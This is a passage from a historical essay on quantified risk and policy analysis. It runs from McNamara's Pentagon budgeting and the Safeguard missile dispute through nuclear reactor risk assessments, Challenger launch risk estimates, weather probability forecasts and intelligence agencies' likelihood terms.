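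Some doubts had come from within RAND. In the 1950s the economist Armen Alchian argued that analysts should compare only weapons that already existed, because nobody could know which new technology would work until several groups had tried. Lofgren points out that Hitch's 1960 book with Roland McKean included a passage defending this kind of duplication. When congressmen read it to him in 1962, Hitch, who was by then centralising control, suggested that McKean must have written it.

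These arguments concern politics, ignorance, staffing and method. None of them depends on Vietnam.

### Why the Pentagon kept it

Enthoven recalls that Richard Nixon came to office promising to rid the Pentagon of the "whiz-kid approach". His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, let the services propose their own forces again, within spending limits that he set, and reduced the analysts to reviewing the proposals. The generals' resentment of the analysts surely contributed to this loss of power. But the five-year programme survived, as did the systems analysis office, under other names.

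Almost everyone disliked PPBS, but it lasted because it helped the department justify its yearly budget to Congress, according to Government Executive's *Defense Beat* (1999). A joint study by the Pentagon and Congress's auditors (GAO 1984) judged the system flexible but said it could be improved. In the same period, U.S. Naval Institute's *PPBS Rude Awakening* listed chronic cost overruns and plans that the budget could not cover, problems McNamara had promised to fix. In 2003 the Pentagon added a review of how it had spent the money and renamed the system PPBES (Jones and McCaffery, *Recent PPBES Transformation in the Defense Department*).

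More recent complaints are mostly about speed. Lofgren (2022), in *Pathways to Defense Budget Reform*, argues that a budget organised by separate weapons programmes, each tied to a plan made years before, makes it hard to adopt new technology. Hale (2021), in *Financing the Fight*, agrees and wants Congress to approve money in broader categories, but thinks the system is clearly better than what existed in the 1950s. Hale was the Pentagon's comptroller under President Obama, so he knew the system well and also had a stake in it. In March 2024, a commission created by Congress went further and recommended replacing the process with a new "Defense Resourcing System". Like McNamara, it wanted better analysis and a closer link between strategy and money.

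Analysts still dispute whether sixty years of systems analysis have left the Pentagon better off. Fay, a defence analyst then at the Niskanen Center, argued that defence is a political problem and that a peacetime military has no measurable output, so McNamara invented some outputs, such as "strategic forces". Since a plan cost the services nothing, they had no reason to ask for less, and the process ended up "less efficient than he found it". In War on the Rocks' *In Defense of Defense Analysis*, RAND analysts John Speed Meyers and Jonathan Wong replied that Fay could not claim both that efficiency was unmeasurable and that it had fallen. They argued that pilots can count hits and misses in training, and that models of particular battles are imperfect but better than dividing the money by bargaining. They also denied that McNamara was politically naive, since PPBS had moved power from the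 services to his own office.

Meyers and Wong are right about the contradiction, but their claim that the Pentagon would be worse off without PPBS is just as hard to test, because no comparable department operated without it.

### Two figures for the same missiles

Systems analysts embarrassed themselves more in a public dispute over missile defence. In March 1969 Nixon proposed Safeguard, a network of interceptor missiles to protect the Minuteman silos. The need for it depended partly on how many silos would survive a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens of MIT, a former Pentagon official who opposed Safeguard, said that at least a quarter would survive even if the Soviet force grew as fast as the Pentagon feared. Albert Wohlstetter, whose RAND studies of bomber bases had helped found systems analysis, calculated that about 5% would survive.

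The difference came from assumptions about how much blast a silo could withstand, how many warheads each Soviet missile would carry, and whether the Soviets could quickly replace missiles that failed. Modest changes in such assumptions have large effects. In a hypothetical example, an attacker aims two warheads at every silo. If each warhead has a 50% chance of destroying its target, a quarter of the silos survive (0.5 × 0.5). If the chance is 78%, about 5% survive (0.22 × 0.22).

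That August the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment against Safeguard, and the system went ahead. Wohlstetter then asked the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for analysts, to examine his opponents' conduct. Rathjens and his colleagues refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was about public policy and that the society had no authority over them. In its 1971 report, the society's committee upheld most of Wohlstetter's complaints, found much of his opponents' analysis misleading or wrong, and proposed guidelines for professional behaviour.

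The inquiry did little to restore confidence. The committee judged only the quality of the analysis and took no position on whether the country should build Safeguard, so its finding that Rathjens had made errors did not settle the main issue. The society's members argued over the report in their own journal the following year, and some objected that the society should never have investigated one side of a political debate. Senators had seen two well-qualified experts produce figures that differed by a factor of five, each favouring the policy its author preferred, and had then seen one expert report the other to a professional society. The United States opened a single Safeguard site in 1975, and Congress voted to close it almost at once, so neither figure was ever tested.

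It is easy to imagine senators concluding that analysis was advocacy with decimals. Yet Congress was hiring analysts of its own at the time.

### More analysts, and a rule for regulators

The political scientist Edward Banfield thought the growth of policy analysis in Congress was a bad development. In *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness*, an essay written around 1980, he put Congress's professional staff at some 28,000, with a growing share trained in policy research. He listed four recently established bodies where most of the analysts worked: the Congressional Research Service (1970), the Office of Technology Assessment (1972), an evaluation division in the General Accounting Office (1974) and the Congressional Budget Office (1974). Congress created the Congressional Budget Office during a fight with Nixon over spending, largely because members no longer wanted to depend on the White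 House for figures. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

The executive branch went the same way. Radin's *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* traces the profession to PPBS, which set up analysis units to advise agency heads. Similar units later spread down through the agencies and outside government. The sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman gives the fullest explanation in *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022). Agencies had created planning and evaluation offices to meet the demands of PPBS, and many kept them after 1971. New policy schools trained staff for these offices, and Wildavsky himself became the founding dean of Berkeley's in 1969. Berman argues that the graduates brought an economist's habit of asking which policy achieves most for its cost, and that this question gradually displaced others, such as whether citizens have a right to a service.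 Her evidence covers officials, advisers and the institutions that employed them, with little on how voters regarded these changes.

Regulation went furthest in requiring quantified analysis. In February 1981 President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of every major rule, generally one with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, and to send the analysis to OMB. Unless the law required otherwise, agencies could issue a rule only if its benefits outweighed its costs. President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with one that required only that benefits "justify" costs, but he kept the cost-benefit analysis and OMB's review.

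This growth in calculation seems to fit Porter's account better than the idea of a simple backlash. After businesses attacked the new environmental and safety agencies for ignoring costs, a president who shared their view took office, and the agencies had to calculate more. Vietnam played almost no part. The growth also fits more ordinary explanations, including a larger government and a supply of economists looking for work.

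Recent changes have gone in the other direction, though selectively. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency group that estimated the "social cost of carbon", the dollar value of the damage from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. A few months later the White House told agencies to avoid using such estimates unless a law required them. Another order restored the 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, with its discount rates of 3% and 7%, replacing a 2023 version whose 2% rate gave more weight to the future. It also told agencies to remove ten existing regulations for each new one and to limit the total cost of rules, regardless of their benefits. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency, in a rule on emissions from gas turbines, stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that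 its earlier figures had implied more precision than the science could support.

Those estimates of benefits were uncertain, as critics of quantification had been saying for decades. But the agency kept estimating what companies would pay or save, and an official who doubted numbers on principle would have dropped those figures too. Leaving benefits out because they are uncertain counts them as zero in the comparison, which is also an estimate and probably a worse one.

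The text of an order therefore reveals little about why officials keep or discard a number, and a file full of numbers does not prove that anyone relied on them. While building Polaris, the Navy became famous for a planning technique called PERT, which broke the project into thousands of tasks and computed which delays would hold up the rest. The Pentagon and NASA told contractors to adopt it, and by 1962 more than 200 major defence projects had begun to. Lofgren recounts what the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky heard when he later interviewed the people who had built Polaris. The contractors' executives said they had not used the data but that the Navy's engineers probably had, and the engineers said they had not used it either.

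## Case history: accident estimates for reactors and the space shuttle

Engineers can estimate the odds of rare accidents with fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the smaller failures that could produce it. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock 2021) attributes the method to Bell Labs, which developed it in 1962 for the Minuteman, a US ballistic missile. In 1975 the US government relied on fault trees when it told the public that nuclear reactors were very safe. It disowned that claim in January 1979, but by the 1990s it was calling for wider use of the same method in regulation. Dated documents from each step show which part of the work officials stopped trusting.

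### How a fault tree works

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which some researchers have since used to estimate the risk from AI, combines the probabilities of the failures that lead to an accident. In a hypothetical example, a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each pump fails once in 1,000 times operators need it. Cooling stops only if both pumps fail, so the analyst multiplies the two probabilities and gets one in a million.

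That answer assumes that the pumps fail independently. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the example of two pumps that fail together because a crew maintained both incorrectly. An event that disables several parts at once is called a common-cause failure. If 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, the chance of losing both this way is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 5 in 100,000. That is 50 times the first answer, and independent double failures add less than one in a million to the total. A third pump of the same make would hardly help, because the shared cause would probably disable that one too.

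Suppose the water from both pumps also runs through a single valve, which sticks shut once in 10,000 demands. Cooling now fails if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks. Because these probabilities are so small, the analyst can add them to get a total of about 15 in 100,000. The valve accounts for two-thirds of that, so the plant's owner should buy a second valve before a third pump. If every probability in the tree were half its true value, the total would be wrong, but the advice would still be right.

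An event tree starts with a mishap and traces what happens as each safety system works or fails. If a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and cooling fails after 15 leaks in 100,000, this path leads to a melted core about once in 7 million years. A full assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands of such paths, but it can include only the paths that somebody has thought of.

### Why the government wanted a number

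In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, told Congress that the worst imaginable reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. It had no method for working out how likely this was, so it polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to Bartel, some experts refused to answer because giving a number would suggest that someone could know the probability.

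A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. The AEC tried to make this figure less alarming by estimating the probability of a major accident. One estimate, based on very little operating experience, allowed for one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation, or two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 quadrillion years. The AEC decided not to publish the update.

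Reactor manufacturers produced similar numbers. Around 1969 General Electric put the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries thought the chance was between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, complained to his superiors of "fake probabilities".

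In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. In March 1972 Hanauer recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to lead it. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. Rasmussen warned him that the results would lack precision.

People at the AEC wanted different things from the study. Its general manager hoped to bury the 1957 report. James Ramey, a commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, resisted any estimate of casualties, joking that he was against the study if it showed a single death. He also had the staff add a comparison of nuclear accidents with everyday dangers. Saul Levine, who ran the project day to day, wanted a tool that would help regulators settle technical disputes. In September 1973, almost a year before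 the draft was ready, Rasmussen told Congress he expected the result to be fairly favourable to nuclear power.

### One number for engineers and another for the public

Congress broke up the AEC, and its regulatory half became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in January 1975. That October the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. About 60 people had worked on it for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They analysed two plants and applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980.

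Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the whole fleet. They expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant. To estimate the worse cases, they used a computer to model 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at one in 100 million per reactor per year.

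The executive summary compared these estimates with other risks. It said the 100 reactors together were as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor striking an American population centre, which would happen once in a million years. Hurricanes killed that many people once every 25 years. By its figures, a person living near a reactor had a one in 5 billion chance of dying in a reactor accident in a given year, compared with one in 4,000 of dying in a car. The year before, AEC chairman Dixy Lee Ray had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice.

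The graphs in the summary counted only people who would die soon after an accident. The team explained in a note that it had no figures on delayed deaths from other kinds of disaster to compare them with. Nine pages later, a table gave 170 extra cancers a year for an accident with a one-in-a-million chance. At that rate, the total over 30 years would be about 5,000. The team gave the uncertainty in the probabilities, a factor of five either way, in small notes under the graphs.

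Although the study offered the public reassurance, its technical volumes gave engineers reason to worry. Regulators had long believed that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million, but the 1974 draft put it at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times as likely. Wellock says this surprised even Rasmussen. Regulation had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe, but the team found that more of the danger came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures.

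### The case against the study

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which MIT physicists had helped to found, published a book-length critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing nuclear policy, disliked supporters' use of the study to help pass a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents. After hearings in March 1977, he asked for a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review all of it. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the panel.

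Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its uncertainty range was too narrow. Rasmussen's team had used cautious regulatory assumptions and given operators no credit for improvising, which would make the figure too high, but it had probably underestimated common-cause failures, which would make the figure too low.

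A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had illustrated both problems. It burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of which mattered for safety. This single fire crippled systems that were supposed to back each other up, and the operators saved the core with emergency repairs.

The reviewers doubted the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added little to the risk. They also found invalid statistical methods, calculations that nobody could trace through the report, and some sound criticisms of the draft that had received evasive answers or none. They said the executive summary described the contents poorly. But they considered fault trees and event trees sound, and urged the NRC to speed up and expand its use of them.

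They also accepted subjective probabilities from people with enough experience. They cited horse racing, where the final odds match the results very closely over the long run. This comparison is too favorable to reactor estimates, because bettors see thousands of races and no commercial reactor had yet melted down.

Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and one of the seven, dissented in a footnote. He doubted that the method could show with much confidence that the melt rate was far below the limit set by experience alone. At that time large American reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a melt. If the true rate were one in 100 per reactor-year, a run that long without a melt would happen about 5% of the time. Experience could therefore rule out rates much above one in 100, but only the trees supported a rate as low as one in 20,000.

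### What the commission withdrew and what it kept

The commission accepted the review in a statement of 18 January 1979, which its chairman sent to Congress along with the orders to staff (Hendrie, 1979). It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. It said that it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable, and that nobody should use the absolute numbers uncritically. Staff had to send the review to every known recipient of the study and distribute the two together from then on.

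In the same statement, the commission still supported "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking". Staff could use the trees to compare designs or rank accident paths, provided that the study's estimates were not the main basis for a decision. They could estimate a system's absolute failure rate only if they had enough data and could either state the uncertainty or err on the side of caution.

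The withdrawal had little practical effect on the regulators. In December 1978 the staff had surveyed their own use of the study, and in March Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer (not the physicist Lewis), circulated the results. Staff had often mentioned the study in licensing work, but it had seldom affected a decision, and they found only three uses that needed another look. The managers who ran the survey worried, however, that the study had influenced opinions in ways no document recorded. Most of the agency's letters on the subject had left out the uncertainties.

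Few outsiders noticed that the commission had kept the method. *The New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study, and *The Washington Post* reported that it now called the study unreliable. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report broadcast that week, Harold Lewis said that reactors had not become less safe, but that people knew less about their safety than they had thought. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the decision had demolished the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe. John Taylor of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse denied that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement. Udall objected to the method itself, because he thought Rasmussen had tried to quantify things that nobody could quantify.

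Many of the agency's own staff seem to have reached the same conclusion as Udall. In the NRC's short history, also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, a former official recalls that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". This was a small backlash in which distrust of one figure spread to a method that the commission had just endorsed.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the statement, pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not work because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. Because of a misleading indicator in the control room, the operators thought the valve had closed. They did not realise that the reactor was losing water, and they shut down pumps that it needed. Part of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

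Rasmussen's team had not predicted this sequence, and the plant had a different design from those in the study. But the accident began with a small leak and continued through human error, both of which the team had ranked among the main dangers. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the NRC was neglecting these findings in its research and rules. The trees had been useful for finding weak points, but the agency had not acted on the warning.

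The accident gave much less support to the overall figure. If the rate was one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt within the first 300 or so was about 1.5%. One event cannot settle a rate, and Rasmussen's team may have been unlucky, but the early accident is evidence that the figure was too low. It also counts against the industry's view. In a comparison with the Lewis review, EPRI, the electricity companies' research institute, agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but argued that the average was probably 12 times too high. If that correction applied to core melts, the chance of a melt that early was about one in 800.

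Official inquiries into the accident called for more risk assessment, and the method came back into use. The histories of this recovery come from the NRC itself, which has an interest in presenting it as a success. They also rely on Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis review, later helped to run the agency's research, and now calls the 1975 study "a major intellectual accomplishment". But the documents support the broad account.

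### From rejection to regulation

By the 1990s the NRC's risk assessments differed from the 1975 study in several ways, most visibly in their purpose. In 1982 the chairman, Nunzio Palladino, listed the uses of probabilistic risk assessment as reviewing licences, writing requirements, judging new designs and deciding what to research and inspect. None of these uses required comparing the risks of reactors with those of meteors, as the 1975 study had done. Some of this work was slow, and the agency did not issue a rule on complete loss of electrical power until 1988, although the 1975 study had identified it as an important route to a core melt.

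Analysts could also count near misses, which are more common than melts. In 1982 the NRC published a study of accident precursors, events that could have led to a melt if something else had gone wrong. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, analysts screened 19,400 reports that plants had filed between 1969 and 1979, studied 529 closely, identified 169 precursors and judged 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. These records let engineers test parts of a tree without waiting for another melt.

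Outsiders had a real chance to influence the next major study, NUREG-1150, which covered five plants. The NRC published a draft in February 1987, substantially changed both the analysis and the report after heavy comment, and issued a second version in June 1989, which went through two more reviews. One was by a committee of American and foreign experts, which the agency set up because it considered the study's credibility critically important to its policy on severe accidents. Rasmussen's team had also invited comments and received about 90 letters, but it had answered some of the best ones badly.

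The final version, published in December 1990, gave ranges as well as averages. Where data ran out, it used formal questioning of expert panels and reported how widely their answers varied. Its results, based on 15 more years of evidence, were similar to those of 1975, though the plants looked somewhat safer.

All four changes came after an accident had renewed regulators' interest in the method, so how much each contributed cannot be determined from the record. Arguments about the method also continued. In the early 1990s the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety questioned how staff were using PRA in decisions, and the agency set up a working group and brought in outside experts to check the group's advice. In August 1995 the commission issued a policy statement that called for more use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data would support it. PRA would complement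 the older approach, which requires designers to provide several independent layers of protection whatever the calculated odds.

A 1998 guide explained how a plant could use PRA to justify a change to the terms of its licence. Under the guide, an increase of less than one in a million in the yearly chance of core damage counts as very small. In 2004 the NRC published a guide to judging whether an assessment was good enough for such purposes, and since 2007 companies seeking approval for a new reactor design have had to describe its PRA and the results. PRA therefore regained nearly all its credibility among regulators and engineers. The same is not true of the public, whose support for nuclear power fell through the 1970s despite comparisons of its risks with those of cars and meteors.

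Once regulators accepted risk assessments, errors in them could affect safety decisions, as happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Regulators wanted plants of its type inspected for cracks, and the owner used its risk assessment to argue for a delay. The NRC agreed, judging that the delay added about one in 200,000 to the chance of core damage. When workers inspected the plant in 2002, they found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold the pressure. Analysts later put the chance of core damage while the hole existed at about six in 1,000, more than 1,000 times the earlier figure, which had not accounted for such a hole.

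### The space shuttle

NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s but gave them up as nuclear engineers were taking an interest, because the results were so uncertain. According to a widely repeated account, one early analysis gave the Apollo programme less than a 5% chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home, and NASA's leaders feared the damage that such figures could do. Apollo then succeeded in six of its seven attempts to land. This publicly discredited the pessimistic estimate, and NASA concluded that it should trust its engineers' judgement.

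In practice NASA trusted its managers' estimates of shuttle risk. The shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

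Feynman showed that simple counting gave a better estimate. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs lowered the rate to about one in 50, and special care might bring it slightly below one in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

For the main engines, Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this came to one surprise per 500 missions for each engine. NASA's managers put the probability of failure at 1 in 100,000, the NASA engineers who reported to them at 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engine, at 1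 in 10,000. These estimates mostly fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which managers have fewer doubts than the people who run the tests. But Rocketdyne's engineers, who were closest to the engine, were far more confident than NASA's.

The managers were confident partly because earlier flights had succeeded. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on some of those flights, and the failure of one such seal later destroyed Challenger. In one case the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed, which officials described as a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through has no safety factor, because its designers never meant the beam to crack.

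NASA returned to PRA after the Challenger accident. In 2011, as the programme was ending, its analysts used what they had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk at each stage of the programme. They put the risk of losing the shuttle at roughly one in 10 for each of the early flights and about one in 90 for each of the last ones. The two rates imply very different chances of losing at least one shuttle by the 25th flight, when the accident happened.

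| Source of estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers before the accident | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Two boosters at 1 in 100 each | 1 in 50 | 40% |
| NASA's analysts in 2011, for the early flights | About 1 in 10 | 93% |

The accident all but rules out the managers' figure, but it is not enough to distinguish between the others. If the risk was one in 10 per flight, NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, so the estimate made with hindsight may be somewhat too high. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

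The reactor and shuttle estimates failed for different reasons. Rasmussen's team calculated the risk but understated the uncertainty. NASA's managers gave a figure that no calculation supported, after setting aside the method that might have corrected it. Both organisations had reason to want a low estimate, since the AEC needed public acceptance and NASA needed money from Congress. Feynman suspected that the need for funding had influenced NASA's figure, though he allowed that managers might sincerely have believed it.

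### Can an accident refute a risk assessment?

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, thinks people should worry more about reactor risk assessment regaining its credibility than about its rejection. His *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) followed the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, which led to meltdowns in three reactors at one plant. Downer noticed that the accident did little harm to the credibility of official risk calculations, because their defenders could always explain it away. They could say that the calculations had never ruled out such an event, that the plant was unlike plants elsewhere, that operators or regulators had broken the rules, or that there had been a mistake, which engineers had since corrected.

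Each of these explanations may be true in a given case, but Downer objects that together they leave no accident that could count against the method. Three Mile Island fits his description well. Its design differed from the plants that Rasmussen's team had studied, its operators made errors, and the industry changed its training afterwards. The 1975 study was also partly out of date by 1978. It had found that a problem with certain valves was the largest single contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and the reactors with that problem had since dealt with it.

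Engineers reply that the corrections reflect real changes to the plants. If a plant replaces a bad valve, the old valve's failure rate no longer describes the plant and should no longer be counted. Budnitz also argues, looking back over 40 years, that the 1975 team missed no important accident sequence and got the frequencies roughly right. An engineer can also use a tree to find the worst valve without trusting its overall accident estimate, as in the example of the two pumps.

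That is a good defence of using the trees to improve plants, but it doesn't answer Downer when officials use the total to reassure people, because the total must then be open to disproof. It can be roughly tested. Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted in major accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one per 7,000 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. Chernobyl's design was unlike anything in the 1975 study, and Rasmussen's team never claimed to cover the whole world. Even so, the study's estimate of one in 20,000 looks three to five times too low, which is just within its stated uncertainty and far closer than the one in a million that regulators had believed before.

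Smaller accident probabilities cannot be checked against the operating record. The roughly 440 reactors running today would take about 2,300 years to accumulate a million reactor-years.

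## Track records: weather, intelligence and bank risk forecasts

Unlike an engineer estimating rare reactor accidents, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow will know the result by tomorrow night. After a few hundred forecasts, anyone can compare the stated odds with how often it rained. Intelligence agencies and banks also make many forecasts that can be checked within days or months. If a good track record can make forecasts credible, or restore their credibility after a failure, it should do so in these fields.

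### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens (0.1 squared) and 0.81 if it does not (0.9 squared). Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

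Forecasters do best on this measure by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster rightly thinks an event has a 90% chance. Forecasting 90% gives an average score of 0.09. Forecasting 99% to sound decisive gives a worse average, about 0.098, because the penalty is larger when the event doesn't happen.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still score poorly. In a town where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who says 20% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. That forecaster's average score is 0.16, where lower is better. A second forecaster says 65% on a quarter of days and 5% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores about 0.09, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Statisticians call this ability resolution.

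### Rain

The US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, experimented with rain probabilities in the mid-1950s and added them to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. Each probability is the chance that at least a hundredth of an inch of rain or melted snow will fall at a particular measuring point, as Wilks explains in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. Some people, including some forecasters, still mistake it for the chance of rain somewhere in a wider area. Some forecasters and members of the public resisted the probabilities at first, and the bureau was also cautious. Under a 1965 memorandum on the National Weather Service's website, selected offices in one region were to make probability forecasts for a six-month test before officials decided whether to continue them and issue them to the public.

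In 1966 the meteorologist Edward Epstein showed how a track record could justify trust in such a number. Before seeing any results, he gave a stated probability about as much weight as the results of ten past forecasts. For a forecast of 50%, he thought the true frequency could easily lie between 20% and 80%. If it then rained on five of ten such days, his best estimate would stay at 50%, but his uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, would fall from 15 percentage points to 11. By 1980, Wilks reports, half a year of forecasts across the country (about 12,000) was enough to reduce this uncertainty to roughly 2.5 points.

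Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities. *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, a 1984 review, described meteorology as the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had evaluated in detail. Wilks calls the official forecasts' calibration over many years excellent.

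The more recent *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from three providers for 734 American weather stations between 2008 and 2010. In the cooler months, the Weather Service's next-day forecasts gave an average 20.1% chance of rain, and rain fell 21.8% of the time. Its three-day forecasts averaged only 16.8%. Part of that shortfall may come from the service's habit of not displaying chances of 0% and usually not 10%, since the researchers counted every blank as zero. Comparing averages is also a weak test, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, overstated the next day's chance of rain in the same months, with an average forecast of 24.8% when rain fell 21.6% of the time. In most cases it added no skill to the official forecasts.

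Meteorologists therefore have good reason to trust rain probabilities. The public's reasons for accepting them are less clear. Hardly anyone keeps track of how accurate they are, and people may have grown used to the numbers.

### Kent's scale

Intelligence agencies have mostly stated their odds in words. *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent for his CIA colleagues, describes an early misunderstanding. In March 1951 the agencies had jointly warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". The head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, what odds it meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official because his staff had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant by the phrase they had agreed on,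 and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart defining the main terms. Their first version had eleven grades, but they decided the evidence could not support distinctions that fine and cut the number to five.

| Term | Probability Kent assigned to it |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
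| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent kept the word "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers never to qualify it. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought his scheme gave language a false precision. He conceded one of their points, that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote. Opposition and indifference wore him down, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. A later editorial note to his essay says his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

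Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed how people understood words for likelihood. They broadly agreed on "probable" and its equivalents but disagreed widely about other expressions. Such confusion could mislead decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, then told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

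### Iraq

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies, stated that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and had an active biological weapons programme. The first claim began with "we assess" and the second with "we judge". After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of either kind of weapon. The main fault lay in the evidence and in how analysts read it, and stating a probability would not have corrected that fault. But readers could not tell from either verb whether the analysts thought they had a 60% or a 95% chance of being right.

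Despite the embarrassment, in 2007 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, rejected numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". It defined its words more carefully instead. By 2015 the Director of National Intelligence had adopted a scale with seven grades of likelihood, each with a numerical range, so that "even chance" meant 45% to 55%. This was close to what Kent had wanted half a century earlier. Analysts did not always use the scale. The 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election included a list of approved terms, but its main conclusions relied on "high confidence" and "moderate confidence".

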